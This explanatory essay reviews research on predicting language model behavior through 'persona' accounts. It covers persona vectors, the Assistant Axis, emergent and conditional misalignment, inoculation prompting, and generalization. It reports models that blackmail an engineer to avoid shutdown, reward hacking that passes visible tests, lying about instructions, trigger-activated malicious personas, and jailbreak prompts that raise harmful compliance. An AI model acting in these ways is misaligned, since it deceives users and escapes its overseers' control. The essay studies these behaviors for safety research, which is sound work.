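Marks and colleagues accept this picture of pre-training, and their persona selection model adds an account of how post-training refines the Assistant. Each training example pairs an input with a response, and training on it makes the Assistant more like someone who would plausibly have given that response.

A developer who wants a model to keep its instructions secret could train it to reply that it doesn't know of any instructions, or that it can't share them. Both replies keep the secret, so a policy description of what the model has learned would treat them as much the same. But the first reply is a lie, and the persona selection model predicts that training on it will make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

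In the strictest version of this idea, training works like Bayes' rule. Suppose the network starts with odds of 19 to 1 that the Assistant is an honest character, and that an honest character would feign ignorance 5 percent of the time and a dishonest one 60 percent. A single example of feigned ignorance then divides the odds by 12, to about 1.6 to 1. Marks and colleagues think this version is probably too strong. The best-known support for the prediction that narrow training can change the whole character is emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code became malicious in unrelated conversations.

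Some odd behavior in ordinary models also fits these accounts. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. Post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded a wish for paperclips, but the paperclip-making AI is a stock example in writing about AI takeover. A Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver an order in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

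A forecaster who reasoned only from the goals that training rewards would have predicted neither of these. But the policy description "it continues text the way people usually do" explains both about as well as a persona does. Researchers also knew of most such cases before Marks and colleagues published their account, so the cases show that the account can explain behavior, but not that it can forecast it.

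### Whether anything besides the Assistant has goals

Even if the Assistant is a character, something else might influence what the model does. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities. On the "operating system" view, the network only runs the simulation, and all the goals in it belong to the characters. On the "shoggoth" view, the network has its own alien goals and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those goals. The name comes from a tentacled monster that internet users draw wearing a smiling mask.

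The "router" view, which lies between these, is that post-training may have added a simple mechanism that chooses which character to write. Suppose a network can write Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case the model misleads its users although neither character is lying. A forecaster could tell which it had learned by asking about other events of 2024 in the same conversation, because Bob won't know about those either.

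Two further views add human-like influences on the Assistant's behavior. In one, an "actor" may be playing the Assistant, a second character whose private aims may or may not affect the performance. In the other, an implied "author" may make the Assistant do something it never planned because the story requires it, as when a decent character in a television drama slowly becomes corrupt.

All of these views lead to the same forecasts in everyday use, but to different ones in extreme situations, such as when the refund agent discovers that an error has given it control of all the company's payments and nobody is watching.

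| View | Source of goals | Forecast for the unwatched agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The Assistant | It does what the Assistant's character suggests, such as reporting the error |
| Router | The characters, plus a simple rule for choosing one | It behaves like some recognizable character, but maybe not the usual one |
| Shoggoth | The network | It may drop the character and do something no human character would |
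| Actor | A second human-like character | A faithful actor reports the error, while an unfaithful one may use the money for familiar human ends |
| Author | An implied writer or plot | It does what suits the story, which may be a fall into temptation |

Marks and colleagues give two reasons why the Assistant might account for nearly everything. First, post-training may mostly bring out abilities the network already has. Second, the network can already write characters with goals, so adapting one is an easier way to satisfy the training than building a new source of goals. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers.

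But programs trained from scratch by reinforcement learning have mastered chess, shogi and Go without any human characters to copy, so enough reinforcement learning on language models might create goals that belong to no character. Marks and colleagues say, from impression rather than measurement, that their account did not seem to become a worse guide to model behavior during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They are unsure whether it will hold up as post-training grows further.

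When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and wrote the rest of the file. A network without post-training might have done the same. This counts somewhat against the shoggoth view, since no hidden goal appeared when the model wasn't writing as the Assistant. But a network with hidden goals might have had no reason to act on them while completing a data file.

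### Persona vectors

Researchers can also look for characters in a model's activations, the numbers that its network computes as it processes text. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the usual method. Researchers prompt a model to display a trait, such as flattery, and then prompt it to avoid that trait. They average the activations over each group of responses and subtract:

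v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it.

The result v is a persona vector. To test whether it affects behavior, researchers add a multiple of it, αv, to the activations h while the model is writing. A positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative one should suppress it.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews this research. Chen and colleagues found vectors for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and later for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humor. Adding the evil vector makes a model malicious on a wide range of subjects. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) extended the method to 53 traits. Adding a vector has the most effect in a network's middle layers and almost none in its late ones. Beckmann and Butlin take this as a sign that the vectors switch the model between ways of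 responding early on, rather than just changing the wording of an answer it has already worked out.

The important finding for the persona selection model is that the Assistant shares these representations with characters in the training text. Marks and colleagues cite Templeton and colleagues, who found internal features for sycophancy, secrecy and sarcasm that become active when the network processes text about people with those traits. Artificially activating these features gives the Assistant those traits. Minder and colleagues found that fewer than 1 percent of the features they examined were specific to the model after post-training.

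Marks and colleagues warn that a streetlight effect may bias this evidence. Representations inherited from human text may be easier for people to interpret than ones the network learned from scratch in post-training, so researchers might find mostly inherited ones even if the others mattered just as much. The small share of new features also doesn't show that they are unimportant, because a goal could depend on very few features.

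A vector measured in one character may also fail in another. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) found that a model represents the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on which persona it has adopted, and that this affects how well probes for the trait work. Beckmann and Butlin describe a vector that tracks which tasks a model likes. In the default Assistant, it responds strongly to creative writing and weakly to writing a scam email, but when the model adopts an evil persona, it responds strongly to the scam. The vector seems to track what the current character prefers, so a forecaster still has to know which character that is.

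### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mapped 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost, in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions as each character under five different prompts, giving 1,200 responses per character. For each character, the researchers averaged the activations from the responses that another model judged to be in character. They then looked for the directions along which these averages differed most.

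Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, explained 70 percent of the differences between characters. The most important direction was nearly the same in all three models. Fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts lay toward one end, and evaluators and consultants toward the other. The models' default behavior lay almost at the evaluators' end, past nearly all the professionals. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activations of the default Assistant minus the average over all the other characters, and this axis pointed in much the same direction as the most important one.

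Such a difference between averages always exists, so finding one means little in itself. The axis's effect on behavior is more informative. When the researchers told Qwen to act as an economist and pushed it away from the Assistant end, it stopped identifying itself as an AI and described being born in São Paulo. Pushing further made some models respond in a mystical, theatrical way.

To find out whether post-training had created the axis, the researchers applied it to Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B as they were before post-training. These models can't hold a conversation, so the researchers had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". Pushing the models toward the Assistant end of the axis made their completions describe therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. The axis was already connected with helpful human characters before post-training,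 which seems to have added the idea of being an AI. This is some of the most direct evidence for the claim that the Assistant grew out of existing characters, though Beckmann and Butlin point out that it comes from a single study of fairly small models.

The same study tests the simulator account's main prediction, that behavior follows the character. The three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5 and 4.5 percent of a set of harmful questions. When a prompt told them to be someone likely to comply, such as a violent extremist, the rate rose to between 65 and 89 percent. A policy summary based on the plain questions would have predicted a rate far too low for the models with these prompts. Other researchers had written the prompts to get around the models' training, so the figures show that a character can have a large effect but don't establish how large the effect usually is.

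Models can also move away from the Assistant without being asked. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with coding and writing, but drifted away in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis.

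Lu and colleagues tested how well this position predicts bad behavior. They gave a model a character and an unrelated question, measured its position on the axis as it answered, and then asked it something harmful. The correlation between position and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position explained roughly 15 to 27 percent of the variation. Responses near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones. Farther away, the rate of harmful answers depended on the character. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A forecaster who sees a model leave the Assistant's usual range should become less confident, but still needs a description of the new character to know what to expect.

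The researchers could also keep models from drifting. Whenever the activations fell below a threshold τ along the axis v, they raised them back to it:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0).

For example, if the threshold is 5 and the model is at 3, the formula adds 2 units of v. If the model is above 5, the formula changes nothing. Applying it reduced harmful answers to the character prompts by nearly 60 percent without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model to one region of the space of characters but "only loosely tethers" it there.

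### Whether a persona is stable enough to predict from

A persona description is most useful when the character stays the same across situations. Beckmann and Butlin ask whether it does, although they are mainly interested in which parts of an AI system might count as a mind. They use "persona" only for a stable set of dispositions that an observer can recognize across conversations, and call anything shallower a role. A helpful assistant playing Voldemort will still refuse a harmful request, but a model that researchers have pushed much more deeply into the part will not. The name "Voldemort" fits both, so a forecaster who relies on the name alone will mispredict one of them.

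Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the space of characters contains a few regions that models tend to enter and do not easily leave. Their best candidate is the Assistant. They also propose the evil persona that appears after some kinds of narrow training, and a character they call Aura, who claims to be conscious and emerges in long conversations about the model's inner life. If they are right, a forecaster can learn how a few personas behave and then work out which one is present. If characters instead vary continuously, the simulator account is the better description, and knowing how one character behaves is of little help in predicting another.

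Beckmann and Butlin tested what keeps a persona going, using a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had taken on the persona Aura. When the model reads a conversation, it stores activations for each earlier word and uses them as it writes. They shifted the stored activations for the model's own earlier turns by about 15 percent along the Assistant Axis, without changing the text. When asked ten times who it was, the model answered every time that it was a ghost in the machine without the shift, and a language model with it. On 12 other questions, the shift lowered its average score from 5.5 to 2.1, on a scale from 0 for the Assistant to 9 for Aura.

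The model's past turns therefore help keep it in character, which supports the idea that a persona lasts at least through a conversation. The drift experiments are harder to reconcile with the idea of regions that resist change. If the latest message largely determines a model's position, the model may stay near the Assistant mainly because most users keep asking for ordinary help. The two findings are compatible, since a user's messages also depend on what the model has said, but nobody has yet shown clear boundaries between personas. Beckmann and Butlin describe the evidence for separate regions as partial.

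The Assistant persona is a fairly good basis for predicting how a model will handle a coding request, but a weaker one for predicting how it will behave in a long, emotional conversation. For such a conversation, it helps to predict first whether the model will still be acting as the Assistant.

### The coin-flip test

Marks and colleagues tested whether the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. Heads means calculating the probability of rolling a seven with two dice, one of the model's favorite tasks. Tails means writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply, one of its least favorite. The message breaks off just as the coin lands, so the network must continue the user's words rather than the Assistant's, which it rarely has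 to do in post-training.

The model continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Marks and colleagues repeated the test in 50 versions, using five liked and five disliked tasks and switching which one went with heads. In most versions, the model favored the liked task. The base model, before post-training, typically gave the two outcomes about even odds.

A pure predictor of text should assign equal probabilities to heads and tails. On real coin flips, this model's probabilities would give an average loss of about 3.2 bits per flip, compared with 1 bit for even odds. This rules out the strictest operating system view, which holds that a model after post-training still only predicts what would plausibly come next.

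A looser version of that view is still possible, in which the Assistant's traits leak into everything the network writes, including other people's lines. Defenders of the shoggoth view can reply that the network itself has preferences, but these would have to match the Assistant's, which would make them much less alien than the view suggests. On the author view, the network may have learned to write stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer, and an actor who shares the Assistant's tastes might do the same. The router view is the hardest to defend, because choosing which character speaks doesn't determine how a coin lands.

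The result could also be explained without preferences, because post-training makes models avoid text that leads to dangerous material, and "tails" leads to a program for mass poisoning. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a document on making anthrax, also outside any chat, it changed the subject every time. Pairing the dice problem with a task that the model dislikes only because it is tedious could separate the two explanations. The odds would still favor the dice problem if the model were acting on a preference, but would be about even if it were only avoiding dangerous text.

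Whichever explanation is right, if the refund agent has to pick claims for inspection "at random" by writing down a number, its choices may not be random. A description of what the Assistant likes may help forecasters predict them.

### Mistakes that no character would make

Language models sometimes behave in ways that fit no human-like character. They have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 and miscounted the Rs in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, answered "No", then apologized and said it was true. Researchers have also found near-gibberish strings that make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse.

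Marks and colleagues attribute these failures to poor rendering, meaning that the network simulates the Assistant, but badly. They compare this with a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known the right temperature, or may have had another purpose, such as sending a coded message. Only the third explanation would count against the persona selection model, and they think most strange mistakes fit the first two.

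This explanation may well be true, but it helps a forecaster only as a hedge that someone can check before the event. A forecaster can easily check it for the letters in "strawberry" by asking the same network to count letters as a schoolteacher, a proofreader and a pirate. If it fails in every role, the limit is in the network, and every persona forecast about counting letters should allow for it. If it fails only as the Assistant, poor rendering is a less convincing explanation.

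The arithmetic example fits the persona account less well. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network has two conflicting ideas of the Assistant, one as someone knowledgeable and the other as someone who answers "No" to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions. But the second idea is a policy description with a character attached. Suppose the model starts with "No" on 30 percent of true sums. A forecaster who expects the knowledgeable Assistant and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.99 will have an average log loss of 2 bits per question. A forecaster who has measured how often the model says "No" and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 will have a loss of 0.88 bits. That improvement comes entirely from counting past answers, not from the explanation in terms of character.

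Marks and colleagues offer a partly predictive explanation of why the strings of gibberish work. Researchers had searched for strings that would make a response begin with something like "Sure", and a character that has agreed to help will most likely go on to help. Anyone can test this by writing the first words of the response for the model, and models do tend to continue from there. The persona description can't predict which strings will produce that first word, because nothing about the Assistant's character explains why gibberish would make it agree.

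A forecaster could exclude such cases in advance by limiting the forecast to messages a person might plausibly write, and could check this by using another language model to measure how improbable a message is. But this limit would also exclude some harmless inputs. When Claude Opus 4.5 received a message consisting only of the word "prompt" in curly brackets, it probably treated the message as part of a computer program, and it wrote many more lines of code instead of responding as the Assistant. Companies that build agents routinely put templates, error messages and fragments of code into a model's context, so a forecaster who excludes all such inputs may have no forecast for much of what an agent does.

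## Fine-tuning experiments on how far a trained behavior spreads

Fine-tuning is a short round of extra training, usually on a few thousand examples of one kind. It is a good test of the three descriptions because researchers know which behavior they trained and can check where else it appears. A policy description suggests that the model will show the behavior on inputs that resemble the training examples, and less often as the resemblance weakens. A persona description suggests that the model will also do other things that a character with that behavior would do, even on unrelated subjects.

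### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user requested Python code. In each, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for, and gave no warning. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional misalignment* how the model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This spread from one narrow kind of bad behavior to other, often worse, kinds is called emergent misalignment.

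Betley and colleagues also ran two controls with similar coding tasks. In one, the assistant wrote secure code. In the other, it wrote the same flawed code, but users explicitly asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither of the resulting models became broadly misaligned. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the original data had the strongest effect on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model.

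*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training data that contained no code. Wang and colleagues generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and paired them with either correct or incorrect answers. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts, counting an answer as misaligned only if it was malicious or promoted something illegal or unethical. All the datasets with incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, and those with correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Turner and colleagues, in which models with only 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40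 percent of the time, while 99 percent of their answers were coherent.

A forecaster who judged similarity by subject would have expected bad answers about cars, and perhaps about bicycles. One who summarized the training as "gives bad advice" might have expected the bank robbery, but probably not the praise for Nazis. The control in which users requested the flaws is also hard to explain by similarity. The assistant's code was identical in both datasets and the users' tasks were similar, yet only one model changed its answers to ordinary questions.

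The persona selection model, in which training changes who the Assistant seems to be, can explain the difference. Suppose a careful character leaves an unrequested security flaw in 2 percent of programs and a malicious one does so in 50 percent. If the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favor of the careful character, two flawed programs reduce them to 1.6 to 1. If the user asks for the flaw, the careful character might supply it 90 percent of the time and the malicious one 95 percent. Two flawed programs would then reduce the odds only to about 900 to 1.

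Taken literally, this calculation predicts that a model trained on 6,000 flawed programs will be malicious almost every time, but even in the models with a rate of 40 percent, most answers were not misaligned. The persona description correctly predicts the direction of the change and explains why the request matters, but a forecaster can't use it to calculate the rate.

### The toxic persona feature

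If fine-tuning makes a malicious character more likely, the network may contain a trace of that character. To look for one, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features (2.1 million in this case), only a few of which are active at once. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad answers, then added each feature's direction to the original GPT-4o's activations to see whether it caused misalignment.

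The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active on jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a persona. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other strong features were related to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

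Misalignment also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers. Its written reasoning sometimes included statements that it was playing a "bad boy" persona. A reward carries much less information than a set of written answers, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the training drew on a character the network could already represent. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of persona features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text connected with the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in previously well-behaved models.

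The toxic persona feature can also serve as an early warning of misalignment. Its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others that Wang and colleagues examined, but partly because they had selected it for rising in nine of the misaligned ones. Mixing good and bad training data provided a better test. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The score began to rise only when the bad share reached between 25 and 75 percent, depending on the subject.

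The name "toxic persona" is less useful for predicting what a misaligned model will do. Steering with the feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate about facts. Each training dataset produced its own mixture of bad behavior, and none matched the effect of any single feature. For example, models trained on insecure code tended to talk about wanting control, while those trained on bad advice tended to give users harmful advice.

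### Inoculation prompting

The harmless result when users asked for insecure code suggests a way to limit the spread. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, began every training example with an instruction (a system prompt) that requested the unwanted behavior, then left it out when they tested the model. In a simple demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. With "You always speak in Spanish" in the training prompt, the model learned to use capitals fairly often but kept answering in English.

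Next they trained models on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models still learned to write insecure code, but they showed far less emergent misalignment than models trained without the prompt. The persona account explains this result the same way it explains the case where the user requests insecure code. The instruction already explains the bad behavior, so the behavior is weak evidence about what the Assistant is like without that instruction.

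Input similarity could also explain some of this, since removing the instruction makes the test prompts less like the training prompts. If so, adding any extra text to the training prompts should prevent emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt describing the code's flaws prevented it. A meaningless string of symbols did not, nor did a placebo prompt that said users often ask for code but didn't mention that the code is flawed.

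Tan and colleagues favor a third explanation, in which training changes a network more when it gives the examples low probability, so an instruction that makes the behavior more likely leaves less to change. This explanation doesn't depend on characters, so it covers the Spanish case too. It also fits an experiment in which they taught a model an invented fact, such as that a character called Alice writes in capitals. A prompt that relied on the invented fact worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned the fact.

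If the surprise explanation is right, a prompt that brings out the bad behavior more strongly before training should protect the model better. A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, found this pattern. Developers can therefore compare prompts without training a model on each one, by measuring how often each prompt brings out the behavior in the untrained model. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), prompts that asked for misalignment often failed to bring it out, possibly because the models refused. The best of ten rephrasings told the model to play a villainous advisor.

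One of Tan and colleagues' datasets fits the persona account poorly. It contained only unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, but training on it still caused some emergent misalignment. Someone forecasting from the persona account would more likely have predicted an eccentric character. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model somehow perceives ill intent in these answers, and the "malicious, evil" prompt did reduce the effect, but nobody would have predicted the misalignment from reading the data.

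### Misalignment that returns with the training context

Models that pass the usual tests after such remedies can still misbehave when a prompt resembles their training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20 percent were for fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

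The table shows three more of their experiments. The prompts in the last column either asked for the answer as a Python string or said it was for a class.

| Training | Misaligned answers to ordinary prompts | To prompts resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chat (GPT-4o) | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful chats (GPT-4o) | Near zero | 0.4% |
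| Insecure code that users asked for (GPT-4.1) | Near zero | 7.1% |

The result in the last row qualifies the original control experiment, although GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. The result in the second row qualifies a finding by Wang and colleagues, who trained a model on insecure code and then reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 percent with just 120 examples of secure code. Ordinary test questions can't show whether this kind of retraining has removed the behavior or made it appear only with certain prompts.

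Here, similarity to the training data predicts when the model will misbehave but not what it will do, because the training data contained poisonous recipes and no harmful answers about boredom. The persona account helps predict what it will do, since someone who poisons fish dishes probably gives other harmful advice. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", which cues in the prompt switch on. A forecaster who has only the persona description, and assumes that the Assistant has either turned bad or stayed good, will be wrong either when those cues are present or when they are absent.

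The cues don't always work through their meaning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a mix of ordinary examples and 90 harmless-looking personal questions with answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. The personal questions all asked for an unusual answer format. When a test question used that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time. Adding the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training almost eliminated these answers in most runs when the test had no system prompt. With the same prompt at test time, the rate was close to 100 percent. It was also substantial with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

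A reader who took that last instruction literally would have predicted the opposite. Similarity of wording explains the result better, but not well enough to make precise predictions. With a related prompt, "When roleplaying, be funny!", some training runs never produced the name and others produced it 90 percent of the time, even though the runs differed only in their random seeds.

### Forecasting the spread from measured rates

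Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) asked in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* whether the amount of spread follows a regular pattern. They fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to show one of two traits. The "unsafe" models learned to give dangerous advice about either medicine or extreme sports, and the "sycophantic" models learned to agree with users' false claims about either law or medicine. The researchers varied the training settings widely, so the models learned their trait to very different degrees. Another language model then judged how often each fine-tuned model showed the trait in its training subject and in others, such as home repairs or finance.

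The rates in two subjects were related by a straight line after a probit transform. This transform, written Φ⁻¹, converts a rate into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve to its left. A rate of 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1, 16 percent becomes −1 and 98 percent becomes about 2. It stretches out the two ends of the scale, where rates would otherwise bunch up against 0 and 100 percent. The relationship is

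Φ⁻¹(rate in the other subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject),

where α and the slope β depend on the pair of subjects. Suppose that for medicine and home repairs α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 84 percent of the time then has a transformed rate of 1. The line gives −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1 for home repairs, which converts back to 54 percent. If the medical rate is 50 percent, the forecast for home repairs is 31 percent.

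Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual penalties against large changes mostly moved models along the same line. These adjustments reduce the spread mainly because the model learns less of the trait. The line was roughly the same for all five models, which makes forecasts for a new model possible.

To test such forecasts, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four of the models and used it to predict the fifth from its rates in the training subject. They scored the predictions by R-squared, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the fifth model's own average. That average is a demanding baseline, because nobody would know it before testing the model. The median score was 0.67 for unsafe behavior and 0.94 for sycophancy, but 7 of the 50 tests for unsafe behavior scored below 0. The lowest score was for a model whose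 rates barely varied, so its average was already a close prediction.

The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits. An error of that size matters little to a forecaster. In the example, suppose the true rate of unsafe advice on home repairs is 54 percent and the line gives 44 percent. The table compares this forecast with two made without the line.

| Forecast | Probability of unsafe advice | Average loss per answer |
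|---|---|---|
| The line, with an error of 10 points | 0.44 | 1.02 bits |
| The model has become a reckless character | 0.90 | 1.61 bits |
| Only medical advice has changed | 0.01 | 3.59 bits |

The best possible forecast, 0.54, would lose 1.00 bit. The persona forecast is much better than assuming no change outside medicine, but most of the remaining improvement comes from the measured rate.

The line is a policy description, since it predicts one measured rate from another without using anything about character. The word "persona" in the paper's title affects only the choice of what to measure. It is useful there, because a forecaster who thought of the model as "wrong about medicine" might never have tested its advice on home repairs. The measured rate also depends heavily on what counts as unsafe. Mukherjee and colleagues scored the same answers by two standards, and 25.4 percent were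 unsafe by their own standard but 4.3 percent by that of Betley and colleagues. Both standards gave approximately straight lines.

This kind of forecast also covers less than the original persona prediction. The line can't predict behavior that nobody has thought to test, because someone has to measure both subjects in other models first. And all the subjects here involve giving advice, so the spread between them is less surprising than a spread from Python code to praise for Nazis.

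### Which layers the training changes

Mukherjee and colleagues changed the slope for unsafe behavior by training only three consecutive layers of the network. Training the last three layers gave a lower slope than training the first three for all ten pairs of subjects. They also compared models that had learned the trait equally well. Among models with a rate of at least 50 percent in the training subject, training only the last layers typically lowered the rate in other subjects by 28 percentage points. Across all rates, the typical difference was only about 2 points, because models that have barely learned a trait show little of it in other subjects.

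The choice of layers made almost no difference for sycophancy. The models were about as sycophantic in other subjects as in the training subject, so "it agrees with whatever the user claims" describes them in every subject tested.

Two other results count against the idea that early layers hold the character and late layers hold habits. An "unsafe" persona vector, like those in other studies, had the strongest effect in the middle layers, and the slope showed no steady trend with depth. The effect of depth also isn't specific to personas, because when Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model to answer factual questions about Wikipedia passages, the gains again carried over less well to other kinds of text if only later layers were changed.

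### Distance from the default persona

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how trained behavior spreads between system prompts rather than between subjects. The work was partly motivated by a report from OpenAI, which had rewarded a model for metaphors about creatures when it was playing a nerdy persona, and then found it mentioning goblins in other conversations. They hypothesize that the persona a model shows without special instructions, its default, also influences its behavior when it plays other personas. Training under a prompt that brings out a persona close to the default would therefore change the default too, and the behavior would spread to other prompts, while behavior trained under a prompt that brings out a very different persona would stay with that prompt.

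They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on four behaviors under 15 system prompts each, which makes 120 fine-tuned models. The behaviors were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users' wrong solutions, and reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. For each model they calculated

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts.

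A model that mentions goblins in 60 percent of its answers under the training prompt and 10 percent under the other prompts has a narrowness of 50 percentage points.

Before this training, Zhao and colleagues estimated how far each prompt's persona was from the model's default. They ran the model on 10,000 web texts with and without the prompt, averaged its activations in each case, and measured the angle between the two averages. Behaviors trained under more distant personas tended to spread less. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, so distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in spread for Qwen and a third for Llama. They say distance can help rank training prompts but doesn't give a calibrated estimate of how far a behavior will spread.

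They then changed the distance by training Qwen, under a "playful mentor" prompt, to answer web texts as it would with no prompt or when playing another character. After this training, they taught it the behaviors under the playful mentor prompt, as before.

| First stage | Distance from default | Narrowness: goblins | Narrowness: sycophancy | Narrowness: reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.022 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
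| Mentor matched to the default | 0.001 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor matched to a "competitor" | 0.014 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Two unrelated characters matched | 0.021 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Matching the mentor to the default made all three behaviors spread more widely, as the hypothesis predicts. The control in the last row barely changed the distance, so it should have barely changed narrowness too, but narrowness fell by 9 points for sycophancy and rose by 7.5 for reward hacking. Some of the change in the other rows may therefore come from the extra training itself. The effect on goblins was also small, given that the distance fell almost to zero.

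Training history had a similar effect. When Zhao and colleagues first taught a model to mention goblins without a system prompt, the sycophancy it later learned under other prompts had a narrowness of 7.4 points instead of 20.7. A forecaster who knows only about the latest round of training would miss this effect.

In a third intervention, they penalized the model during training for changing its answers under the default prompt. Qwen mentioned goblins in 61 percent of answers under the training prompt but in only 4.5 percent under others. Without the penalty, the figures were 56 and 39.4 percent. The penalty covered only the default prompt, so its effect on other prompts is good evidence that they share something with the default. In a reinforcement learning experiment, the penalty cut reward hacking from between 42 and 55 percent to at most 0.2 percent, but this included the training prompt,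 where hacking could have continued under the hypothesis. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the penalty kept the model from coming across the trick often enough to be rewarded for it.

The hypothesis could explain inoculation prompting if "You are a malicious, evil assistant" brings out a persona far from the default. But inoculation worked less well in the reinforcement learning experiment, where a prompt encouraging the hacks still left hacking rates between 23 and 45 percent under other prompts. The "distance between personas" is a distance between average activations, and one could equally call it a measure of how similarly the network represents two prompts. The hypothesis would then be an input-similarity account with a better measure of similarity than shared words.

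### When good behavior does not spread

A developer who trains a model to behave well wants that behavior to spread as far as possible. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, a model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and it has the chance to blackmail him. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time, averaged over three kinds of scenario.

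The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a very similar temptation. This lowered the rate of misbehavior only to 15 percent. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1 percent. However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits of other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such cases, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not.

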